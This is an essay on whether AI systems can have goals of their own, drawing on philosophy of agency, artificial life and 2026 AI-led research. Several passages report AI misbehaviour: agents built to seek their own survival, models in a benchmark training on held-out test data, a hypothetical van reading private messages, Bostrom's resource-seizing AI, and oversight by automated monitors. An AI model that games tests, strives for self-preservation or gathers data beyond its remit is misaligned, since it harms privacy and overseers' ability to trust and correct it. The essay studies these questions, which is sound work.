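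Fischer and Ravizza require more than weak responsiveness to reasons. A man who would refrain from a theft only if the owner were wearing a green hat responds to something, but not in a way that makes sense. They require an understandable pattern in the reasons a person recognises, some of which must be moral, and at least some ability to act on them. They also require the process that leads to the action to be the person's own. A person makes it her own by coming to see herself, on the basis of evidence, as the source of her actions and a fair target for praise and blame.

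The overnight agent could meet part of this standard. It should stop looking up train tickets if it learns the user has already bought one, and leave a document alone if it finds that it is someone else's medical record. Researchers can test this by changing the facts and watching what the agent does. Taking responsibility is much harder to test, because a model can easily write that it accepts blame and may do so only because of its training.

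This last requirement makes history relevant again. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on a person's past, but he thinks it requires the right events in that past, not just the absence of certain wrong ones. On this view, a machine could start with goals that came entirely from people and later make them its own, as children do.

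Sekatskaya describes how a system's goals might become its own. The system would need a stable core of preferences, higher-order goals and ways of reasoning, which she calls a personality frame. If the system changed itself in response to experience, the change would be its own as long as it fitted this core and did not come from a programmer's intervention. She expects this of future systems with lasting memories, not of current ones. The core would still come from training, but people don't create their own initial character either.

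Nobody intended the CoinRun agent's goal of running right, yet the goal is not its own by Frankfurt's standard or by Fischer and Ravizza's. The agent has no attitude towards running right, and it hardly responds when the coin is moved, which is the best possible reason to do something else. A person who adopts her parents' ambition after careful thought has a goal that came from others and is still her own. Whether a goal came from someone else is therefore a poor guide to whether it is one's own.

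### List's three conditions for free will

The philosopher Christian List leaves out origins altogether. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that anything has free will if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action to choose from.
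- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A state makes the difference to an action if the action would not have happened without it and would have happened in similar circumstances with it. The overnight agent represented the tickets as likely to sell out. That representation made the difference to its search for the dates if the agent would not have searched without it, and if the agent searches in similar cases whenever it represents the tickets that way.

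List argues that a computer can have more than one possible action even though its operations are deterministic, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Given the state of every circuit, only one thing can happen next. But many different circuit states fit the same beliefs and goals, and these states can lead to different actions, so more than one action is possible at the level of beliefs and goals. List says the same of people and their brain cells.

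List concludes that AI systems can have free will, and that the idea is much less far-fetched than people tend to think. He does not try to settle whether any current system has it. He does not see a problem with systems acting only when prompted, and compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the time. Rehak's claim that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation would count against their meeting List's first condition for free will. But List cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's finding that language models had learned representations of space and time that held up when the prompts changed.

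List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether that would best explain its behaviour. He denies free will to a chess computer because a fixed rule explains its moves equally well. If a system is too complex for such an explanation to be practical, he would treat it more as we treat people. One objection is that a machine could then lose its free will when researchers understood it better. List can reply that explanations are only evidence of a system's capacities and do not create them. But the difficulty of explaining a large network in other terms is weak evidence that it makes choices, since the weather is difficult to explain too.

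The strongest objection is that Ernie and Plum meet all three conditions. They have goals, they consider alternatives, and their intentions control what they do. If manipulation can take away a person's freedom, then the conditions are not sufficient, and a machine with a designer could meet them and still be unfree. List argues that nobody controls everything that shaped their character, so free will cannot require it. This is true, but a critic can require much less, for example that no other agent shaped a person's character to make them perform a particular action. Most people meet that requirement. List could say that Ernie is free, which fits his view well, but he would have to defend it.

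### Who answers for what the machine does

List distinguishes free will from moral responsibility. A chimpanzee may choose what to do, but it largely lacks the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires. An AI system could be in the same position. So even if List is right about free will, Popa may be right that people should answer for what AI systems do.

Designers can be responsible for what a system does even if some of its goals are not theirs. If a dog bites a visitor, the owner may have to pay, particularly if she knew it was bad-tempered and left the gate open. Nobody concludes that she wanted the visitor bitten, or that the dog's wish to bite was really hers. Similarly, a company can be responsible for releasing a system whose goals it never intended and did not try hard enough to discover. Popa is right to insist that we ask what the designers were trying to do, but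 the reason to ask is that they made and released the system, and that reason holds no matter whose goals the system had.

Popa might reply that a dog has goals of its own because it is an animal that pursues survival and reproduction, and that a machine has nothing comparable. But in that case, the machine lacks goals of its own because it is not alive, not because its goals came from people.

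## Whether only living things have goals of their own

Johannes Jaeger, a researcher and philosopher in Vienna, thinks that machines have no goals of their own because they are not alive. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that even a bacterium acts for itself and that no computer program does. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism continually makes and maintains itself.
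2. Its most basic goal is therefore to go on existing, and nobody gave it this goal.
3. An algorithm does not make or maintain itself. People supply its instructions, its objective and the computer it runs on.
4. An algorithm's goals are therefore "always imposed from outside".
5. Only something that can set its own goals is an agent, so algorithms are tools that agents use.

Jaeger bases the ownership step on different grounds from Popa, who disqualified a machine's goals because people had supplied them. For Jaeger, as in the minimal definition of agency, a goal has to arise from a system's work to keep itself going. A machine that searched for prime numbers because of a chip fault would fail this test, even though nobody gave it the goal.

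### How a cell makes itself

The first premise describes autopoiesis, which Jaeger explains with a single living cell. The cell's metabolism turns nutrients into large molecules, including proteins and the fatty molecules of its membrane. A new protein is a long chain that must fold into the right shape to work, and it folds properly only if conditions inside the cell, such as acidity, are right. The membrane maintains these conditions by letting some chemicals through and pumping others in or out. The pumps are themselves folded proteins, as are the enzymes that drive the metabolism. Each process depends on the others, and the cell itself makes all the machinery they need.

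The cell still needs food and energy from outside. A candle flame also needs outside fuel, and it keeps itself going for a while by melting the wax that feeds it. But Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that a flame hastens its own end by using up whatever sustains it. A cell spends much of its energy rebuilding the structures that direct how it uses energy.

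One could object that this describes what a cell does, not what it aims at. Jaeger answers that having a goal, in his sense, requires no thought or intention. A bacterium that swims towards food has a goal because its behaviour helps keep it alive. But on an equally undemanding view of goals, such as Dennett's, a chess computer has goals too. Jaeger's argument therefore depends on the claim that self-maintenance makes a goal the organism's own.

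### Goals that work against survival

Organisms do many things that shorten their lives. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a person, and most Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by inclusive fitness, the principle that evolution can favour behaviour that harms an animal but helps its offspring and relatives. He treats human suicide as an exception, in which a person has to overcome a strong instinct to survive.

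Inclusive fitness may well explain why bees sting, but the explanation is that stinging helped the relatives of earlier bees. The second premise would instead need an explanation based on how the individual bee maintains itself.

Human goals raise the same difficulty. A woman on hunger strike wants a prisoner released more than she wants to eat. Her cells keep maintaining themselves as far as they can, but that does not explain her demand. Few people would say that only the wish to eat is really hers.

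Jaeger could reply that self-maintenance makes her the kind of being that can have goals, and that such a being can then acquire other goals. Hamidi and Deacon similarly regard a self-sustaining process as necessary but not sufficient for human agency. This is reasonable, but it no longer explains why any particular goal is her own. If she can read about the prisoner in a pamphlet and adopt the cause, a goal can come from outside and still be hers. The objection to algorithms would then have to be that they cannot make a goal their own, wherever it came from.

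### Robots that look after themselves

Jaeger's second contrast is about embodiment. Engineers keep software and hardware apart so that one computer can run many programs. A program does not build the chip it runs on, and engineers can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works. In a cell, DNA holds the instructions for making enzymes, and enzymes read and copy the DNA, so the instructions and the machinery produce each other. Jaeger argues that putting a program in a robot does not change this, because someone else has to provide its sensors and motors.

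Some living things can also be stored, which weakens the point about storage. Clinics freeze human embryos and thaw them years later, and a dry seed can lie dormant for decades before it sprouts. Being easy to pause does not show that a thing has nothing at stake while it is running.

A robot that had to find its own power and repairs would be a better test. *Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes machines that grow by consuming other machines. According to Columbia University's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, they can also repair and improve themselves with parts from other robots or their surroundings. This is a step towards what cells do, but a cell breaks down its food and makes new parts from it, whereas these robots reuse existing parts.

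Jaeger, in *The Cyborg Myth*, argues that even if software one day ran the factory that makes a robot and its chips, something would have to make the factory's machines, and something else would have to make the machines that make those, until somebody outside the system steps in. A cell escapes this regress because its parts make one another. A group of factories could escape it in the same way if together they made every machine that any of them needed. People would have to build the first factories, but every cell also got its first enzymes from a parent cell. Jaeger himself says it is hard to explain how all of a cell's processes could have started together. The regress shows that present computers do not make themselves, but it does not rule out a machine that could.

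Organisms also depend on things they cannot make. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, notes that people need certain amino acids from their food and that viruses need a host's entire metabolism. He thinks language models come close to meeting the autopoietic definition of life, because they already write code and data that developers use to train and run them. That assessment seems generous, because a cell that stops making its membrane dies, whereas a language model that never wrote training code would run just as well.

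### Machines with needs

Some researchers want to give machines needs without waiting for machines that can make themselves. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) observed that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without saying whose goals. They proposed machines whose overarching goal would be self-preservation. Their model was homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, energy and other conditions within the range it needs to survive.

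Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns this idea into a reward. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, use a formula that compares an agent's condition before and after it acts:

```
Reward = β × (D before − D after)
D = (energy − set point)²
```

D is the agent's drive, which grows as its energy moves away from the set point, and β scales the reward. In one of their simulations, the set point is 0 and β is 100. Every step uses 0.003 units of energy and a meal adds 0.1. If the agent's energy is at −0.5, eating gives it a reward of about 8.8, because D falls from 0.25 to about 0.16. If its energy is at 0, the same meal gives it a reward of about −0.9. The agent can therefore learn to eat when its energy is low and stop when it is not, without anyone telling it when to do either.

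But Yoshida and Man chose the set point and how much energy each step used and each meal restored. They also chose whose needs would affect the agent's reward. In a simpler simulation, an agent could either eat or pass food to a partner that could not get any otherwise. When the agent's reward depended only on its own energy, it rarely shared, even when it could observe that its partner's energy was low. When the researchers added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, it learned to share.

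Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, objected that earlier machines of this kind only followed an instruction to keep some arbitrary number within a range, and that nothing those machines did could damage their own workings. They built a network that classifies images of handwritten digits and can "ingest" some of them. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raises its learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each example, and ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowers it. If the network misreads a digit, it may therefore harm its own ability to learn. They tested it by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits. At 500 swaps per pass through the data, a network with a fixed learning rate did little better than guessing, while the network whose learning rate depended on what it ingested kept improving.

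This network's mistakes do have consequences for it. But it ingests a digit only if it calculates that the resulting change would make it more accurate on recent examples, and accuracy at labelling digits is what the researchers wanted from it. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes giving robots internal variables for energy, mechanical strain and heat, along with a number that sets how much these weigh against the robot's task, and somebody would have to choose that number too.

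Hamidi and Deacon make this objection to any agent that inherits its reward from an engineer. They write of such an agent that "its normativity is borrowed, not generated", and that a reward for curiosity merely replaces one human-designed objective with another. They apply the same scrutiny to animals. Researchers explain an animal's rewards by its set points, and its set points by evolution, but evolution needs things that already maintain and copy themselves. Hamidi and Deacon think the explanation can stop only at something that acts to preserve itself.

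An animal did not choose its set points either, as the comparison with evolution suggests. The better reason to distinguish it from Yoshida and Man's agent is that an animal's body depends on staying near its set points. A woman's body would fail if it were far hotter or colder than 37 degrees, but an energy level of 0 is good for the simulated agent only because the program defines it that way. The researchers could move the set point to 5, adjust the limits to match, and leave the agent no worse off. This objection does not apply to every need that an engineer designs, because a robot with an empty battery stops, whatever its program defines as good.

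In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to make survival a practical problem for language-model agents. They ran six agents built on OpenClaw for about twelve weeks. Each call to a model used up part of an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. One agent initially woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. The agents changed their strategies as money ran low, and one became the first in the project to earn income from outside.

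Masumori and colleagues do not claim to have created artificial life. People still opened accounts for the agents and repaired failures. The researchers had also removed or reversed some of OpenClaw's default instructions, including one against self-preservation, so the agents' efforts to survive were partly designed. Running a model cost real money, but "death" was the researchers' own rule, and anyone with an agent's files and some money could presumably start it again.

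### Organisation and material

Functionalists hold that having a mind, or having goals, depends on how a system's parts work together, not on what they are made of. Jaeger partly agrees. He writes that the difference between living and non-living matter is "one of organization rather than composition", and he accepts that life could exist in very different chemistries. Hamidi and Deacon think that life began when two processes that would each have exhausted themselves alone kept each other within limits. They call this a recipe that does not depend on any particular material. So none of them would deny that a machine could have goals just because it contained no living cells.

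People who think only living things have goals of their own disagree with functionalists about whether software could have the right organisation. In 1988 the computer scientist Hans Moravec put forward an argument that it could, which the philosopher David Chalmers developed in 1995. In this thought experiment, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with electronic devices that do the same job. If she goes on thinking and wanting things as before, then thinking and wanting don't depend on what the parts are made of.

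Jaeger objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. A neuron grows, maintains itself and responds to its surroundings in ways that change with its history, so nobody could list everything a replacement would have to do. He adds that her mind might disappear at one particular swap, and that we could find out only by doing the experiment.

Jaeger is right that Moravec's thought experiment does not prove that a computer could have a mind. But a functionalist does not need a perfect copy of a neuron. An artificial heart pumps blood even though it does far less than living heart tissue. We still need to know which functions matter for having goals. Jaeger's answer is the ability to make oneself, but that is the view he set out to defend, and showing that Moravec's argument fails does not make it more likely.

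Software can also imitate self-making, as Jaeger grants, by reproducing the circular organisation of a cell inside a simulated world. But he argues that no simulation can capture everything a living thing might do, citing mathematical work by the biologist Robert Rosen. Even if Rosen was right, that would not show that a simulated creature has no goals. Jaeger thinks a bacterium has goals, even though it cannot do everything a dog might do.

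### Large worlds and engine blocks

Jaeger takes his third contrast from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 distinguished small worlds from large ones. In a small world, someone has defined every possibility in advance, as with the van that had to choose between two roads. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism has to identify its problem before it can solve it. Jaeger thinks algorithms exist only in small worlds, however much data they have, because people provide the objective and the data's format. Even a bacterium copes with a large world, since it can tell food from poison. But he says it does this with evolved mechanisms, so the bacterium did not work out the difference for itself either.

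Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that "Algorithms cannot jury-rig", meaning that they cannot improvise with whatever is at hand. Their example is an engine block, which can power a car but can also serve as a tractor's chassis or a paperweight, hold bottles of wine in its cylinders, or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, or deduce from its use as a paperweight that it could crack a coconut. They argue that an algorithm works only by deduction from what is already in its program, so it could find the coconut use only if the program included the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable.

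They extend this to a robot that has the goal of opening coconuts and has only an engine block to work with. Moving about at random, it might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it would not know that this was the property to look for, or that it had made progress. If the solution took several such steps, the robot would need luck at each one. *Emergence of Organisms* (2020) describes a floor-sweeping robot that has this kind of luck. It gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps near its charging sockets, so it can reach the sockets faster.

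This is a testable claim about behaviour, and the evidence is now against it. Nobody gives a language model a list of uses for engine blocks, though it may suggest cracking a coconut on one because its training data included the suggestion. But agents on a simulated island learned to throw blocks higher by jumping, a technique the researchers did not know was possible.

Roli and colleagues anticipated an objection like this from machine learning. They replied that the algorithm and its training implicitly determine everything a system can find. If "implicitly" covers whatever a system can learn, no discovery could count against their claim. The claim would then also apply to the New Caledonian crows whose improvisation they admire, since a crow's brain and senses also limit what it can learn.

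Mathematics is a good test because Roli and colleagues use it as an example themselves. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, compared his work to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch. Roli and colleagues hold that such an insight "is not algorithmic". Jaeger conceded in 2023 that algorithms outperform people at proofs with a great many steps, but later results involve more than length. In two Google DeepMind systems, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs while other software scores the results and keeps the best. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) used one of these systems, FunSearch, to look for large sets of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. It found a set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov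 and colleagues (2025) report that the other system found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

These results count against the claim that algorithms cannot have new ideas, even if the results were already implicit in the axioms of mathematics, because the same could be said of Wiles's proof. A better objection is that both problems were well defined and people had posed them long before, so the results do not show that a machine can tell which problems are worth solving. According to Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), notes to an interview from July, that ability is a fundamental difference between living organisms and AI.

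### Finding things and wanting things

No proof, however original, could settle whose goals a system has, because that is a separate matter from what the system can do. A system that proves a conjecture because its developers asked for a proof has done something very difficult in pursuit of their goal. Even a machine that chose problems brilliantly might be choosing them for someone else. A bacterium can't prove conjectures, but if Jaeger is right, its goal of staying alive is its own.

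Roli and colleagues argue that algorithms cannot improvise because they cannot want anything, and so nothing is relevant to them. If algorithms do improvise, then either they want something or improvising does not require wanting. Jaeger can choose the second option and keep his view about goals, but he then loses the most promising way to test it. Roli and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to tell real agency from a good imitation by observing behaviour, but reply that their account also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That is a good reason to think that organisms differ from programs, but not to think that only things that maintain and repair themselves can have goals.

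A bacterium's goals are its own in the sense that it will itself fall apart if it fails to meet them. A hunger striker's goal is her own in another sense, because she has thought about it and stands by it even though her body would be better off if she gave up. A machine might come to have goals of its own in only the second sense. It could examine its goals and drop some for good reasons, and still have nothing to lose if someone switched it off.

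Even if Jaeger is right that no present machine has goals of its own, a machine's goals don't necessarily belong to people. The CoinRun agent was not acting on anyone's behalf when it ran past the coin to the end of the level, which counts against his claim that an algorithm either acts on behalf of an agent or does not act at all.

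## Whether people will keep choosing the questions

Jaeger holds that algorithms can only be tools, because they have no goals of their own. Someone unconvinced by his argument might still want AI systems to be tools. Even if machines can seek information without a human will behind each inquiry, developers could try to build ones that look into only what people ask about. Several researchers have proposed such designs, mostly because they expect them to be safer than agents.

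### Systems that answer but do not act

The simplest design is what Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Bostrom contrasted it with a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign, which pursues a broad aim without waiting for commands. An ordinary chatbot is roughly an oracle, while an always-on assistant that looks through its user's apps for ways to help is more like a sovereign on a very small scale. A person puts each question to an oracle and decides what to do about the answer, but the oracle still has to ask smaller questions along the way. If an engineer asks whether a bridge is safe, the oracle may have to work out for itself that the age of the bolts matters.

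In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought it had neglected the difference between agents and tools. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the user is free to ignore it. He described the difference roughly like this:

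```
Agent:  1. Work out which action A would maximise P, given the existing data D.
        2. Do A.

Tool:   1. Work out which action A would maximise P, given the existing data D.
        2. Show a person A, its likely effects and the alternatives.
```

A tool and an agent share the same first step, so a tool need not be less intelligent than an agent. But the tool works with existing data. If it needs information that is not in that data, a person has to get it.

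The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues made a more detailed proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want developers to build a non-agentic system, called Scientist AI, that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will damage a patient's liver. Under one theory, which has a probability of 0.7, the risk is 10%, and under a rival theory, which has a probability of 0.3, it is 60%. The system should answer 25%, the average weighted by each theory's probability, whereas a system that used only the more probable theory would answer 10%.

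A Scientist AI could help people choose experiments. It would treat "Which of these tests would teach us most?" like any other question and use the formula for information gain to answer it. Someone else would then decide whether to run the test. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail for agents that other people build anyway. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance was above a set limit. The limit would have to be very low, because an agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, has about a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. People would also no longer choose the questions, since the agent would decide what to investigate and the Scientist AI could only veto it.

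None of these designs protects against a person who asks an oracle how to poison a reservoir. They also don't entirely remove the system's influence on the world, since its answers can have effects. A bank might publish an oracle's forecast of how many customers will withdraw their savings next month. If the developers rewarded the oracle for forecasts that came true, it might learn to predict a panic, because the prediction would cause one. Developers could avoid this by training the system only to explain past observations, and never on what happened after people read its answers. That would give the Scientist AI an advantage over a chatbot that learns from its users' reactions.

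### Why people turn tools into agents

Tools also tend to recommend that people let them act as agents. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone who asks a tool for the best realistic plan to achieve a goal with the resources at hand. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be better at the job than anything else the person controls, so the best plan may be to let it act. Despite the title, the tool doesn't need to want this. The person can refuse, but must then settle for a plan that the tool has rated as worse.

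The writer Gwern Branwen argues more broadly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outperform tools. A tool has to wait for a person to approve and carry out each action, so a company that uses agents will be faster than a competitor that uses tools. Branwen also argues that a system learns better if it can choose what to compute, which data to learn from and which experiments to run, so agents will eventually be more intelligent than tools.

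An agent can learn much more from the same number of experiments if it chooses each one in light of the previous result. Suppose a material fails at some temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees, and each test shows whether it survives a particular temperature. An agent can test 512 degrees first, then 256 or 768 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests narrow the range to one degree. A tool that receives the results of ten tests at random temperatures is left with a range of about 170 degrees on average.

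The history of language models is a partial reply to Branwen. These models got most of their knowledge by learning to predict an enormous body of text that they did not choose. If most of a system's intelligence can come from this kind of training, developers can put it in a predictor that does nothing by itself and add a little agency only where it is needed. However, developers have found agency very easy to add, since a model trained on millions of human plans can write one when asked. The difference between a tool and an agent may therefore be just the few pages of code in an agent loop.

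A better reply is that choosing experiments is very different from choosing what to do with one's life. In the example, the agent picked ten temperatures, but a person decided that the material's breaking point was worth knowing. Branwen's argument about learning gives developers a reason to let agents choose experiments, but much less reason to let them choose their own goals. But large problems contain smaller ones, so an agent asked to make an engine more efficient has to decide whether the material's breaking point is worth knowing, as well as which temperatures to test.

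Events have favoured Branwen on the economic question. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. It adds that training models to be effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whether or not anyone intends it. The always-on assistants that companies released in 2026 fit the first point well. The second is harder to establish, because the companies were also deliberately training for agency.

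### Who directed research in 2026

The old argument would still hold in practice if people kept choosing what AI systems investigate. In a research project, someone has to choose the problem, the method and each successive experiment, and by 2026 people had begun to leave some of these choices to AI systems while still making others themselves.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated choosing experiments from carrying them out. It used eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test chose the method and every experiment but described them only in words, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Each attempt could use 40 hours on a single AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits.

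Claude Opus 5.5 used the computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Only two experts attempted some of the problems, so the model was not compared with all 24 experts on every problem. A run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The models still had weaknesses as experimenters. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by luck and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to luck. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None of these, and none of the experts' submissions, had a component that was new to the literature.

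People had also decided what counted as success. In a variation on four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that they would receive a score but not how it would be calculated. The efficiency of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, although with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. Without being asked, the models sensibly built their own test sets in almost every run to find out how they were doing.

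People and AI divide ordinary programming work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude most of those about how to do it.

Within AI companies, people have handed more of the research to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that "led" refers to the second-highest level of a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, at which the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. Anthropic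 put none of the work it measured at the highest level, at which the AI needs no people. So in the work that Claude led, people typically set the problem, and Claude chose most of the method and the experiments.

The estimate deserves some caution. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, grouped them into categories, and had Claude research how staff did each kind of work and how far AI was involved. A separate Claude model then assigned the levels. An error in those ratings could change the figure considerably, but only a strange error would explain the whole trend, because the same measure was below 1% in February.

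Anthropic has also compared people and models on choosing the next step in a research session. The best model's suggestion beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026, according to gentic.news's summary of the company's *When AI builds itself*.

Two results in mathematics and computer science went further. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false for n variables meets a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The hypothesis was that the time this takes must grow exponentially with n. An internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input, but the problem came from people. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had stated the hypothesis in 1999, and computer scientists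 had cared about it ever since.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November was more of a collaboration. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, chose the problem, which he had wanted to solve since he was a student. In his account, he had Claude combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and guided it to a similar situation in the real problem. After that Claude took over more and more of the method, proposing, for example, how many times to repeat the central step. Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that parts of the proof lie in areas where he has little expertise. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his computer checks of all 17 million lines found no errors.

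In all these cases people posed the problem, sometimes long before the machine existed, which gives some support to Samuel's view. But Alpöge had no view about how often to repeat the central step until Claude made its suggestion, so the wish to know that did not come from Alpöge.

### Picking problems worth solving

People might keep choosing the problems because they are better at it. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste to include picking interesting problems, but they did not measure that part. Hall and Myers (2026) tried to measure it in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* by comparing AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. The comparison is demanding, since most political scientists would presumably fail it too.

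In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, a test made up of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model has to say which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would give the same answer about 77% of the time. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models read the research literature up to 2025 and propose what to do next, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with research published in 2026. The models predicted the general directions of research well but specific approaches far less well.

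Both tests measure agreement with people, so a model with better taste than theirs would score poorly. This is hard to avoid. The result of an experiment can show who was right about it, but whether a problem was worth solving depends partly on what people care about. A model could know everything about malaria and baldness and still need people to tell it which matters more, or at least need to have learned the answer from them. That gives people a lasting reason to choose the broad problems, even if models become better at judging which ones they can solve.

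People can also keep choosing the problems without slowing research much. Someone who chooses a project's subject delays it once, while someone who approves every experiment may delay it a hundred times a day. Competition should therefore lead people to give up choosing experiments first and choosing problems last. Competitive pressure is already considerable. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October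 2026* (2026).

The danger is that people will keep choosing the problems, but in terms so general that their choices settle very little. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic in June described a possible future in which AI development is largely automated but people still set the direction of research. Setting the direction could mean choosing among detailed research programmes, or it could mean telling several thousand agents to make the next model better and leaving them to decide what is wrong with the current one, what to measure and what to read. In the second case, the human role in the research would be about as indirect as the role of OpenAI's engineers in Seiler's train tickets.

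### Information that nobody wanted gathered

Even if people keep choosing the problems, and choose them in detail, the system may find out things they would rather it didn't, because gathering information is a subgoal of almost any goal and a request rarely lists what is off limits.

When the driverless van was 60% sure of road A, the traffic report was worth 20 points. Suppose the van could instead read the private messages of drivers already in the hills, which would reveal the open road 95% of the time. Reading them would be worth 35 points, so the van would do so unless someone had blocked its access or set a penalty of more than 15 points. Its engineers supplied the goal and every number in the calculation, but they may never have thought about private messages. A person who sends a colleague to find out which road is open relies on the colleague to care about other people's privacy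 without being reminded.

Bostrom imagined an extreme version, in which an AI whose only end goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computing equipment to help with the calculation. Present models seem to pick up a good deal of ordinary restraint from human writing and later training, and nobody gives them a single goal to pursue regardless of the consequences. But a person chose the question in Bostrom's example, so the danger does not depend on who chooses it.

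Milder cases occur in practice. The rules for every problem in TasteVal forbade the models to train on the data reserved for checking their progress. Training on it anyway was the most common violation and accounted for a third of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn threw out. They found no violations in the official submissions of the latest leading models, and they attribute this partly to careful prompts and a well-designed test environment. More serious incidents have occurred outside such tests. In 2026 METR investigated one that involved AI agents, hacking, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

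A safeguard that limits what an AI system can do may not limit what it can find out. OpenAI's dots have read-only access between conversations, which stops them from deleting a medical letter but not from reading it. Even an oracle that can only answer questions may have to look things up first, so its developers need to decide what it may read as well as what it may do. The most dependable protection is to keep private information out of the system's reach, but this makes the system less useful. A dot that could not read its user's email would not have noticed the missing invoice.

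Companies also rely on people to supervise. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems improving AI systems with nobody in control. But software does most of the monitoring at Anthropic. IT之家 reports that one program there examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 before they took effect, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another program reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read the 50 or so with the highest priority. Staff see other work in the normal course of their jobs.

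People who do read the work may not be able to follow it, as Wiener feared. Alpöge released his proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. That did little harm, because the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Most research can't be checked this way. If an agent reports that a new training method is safe, its supervisors have to understand the experiments, and know which ones it decided not to run, before they can tell whether the agent is right.
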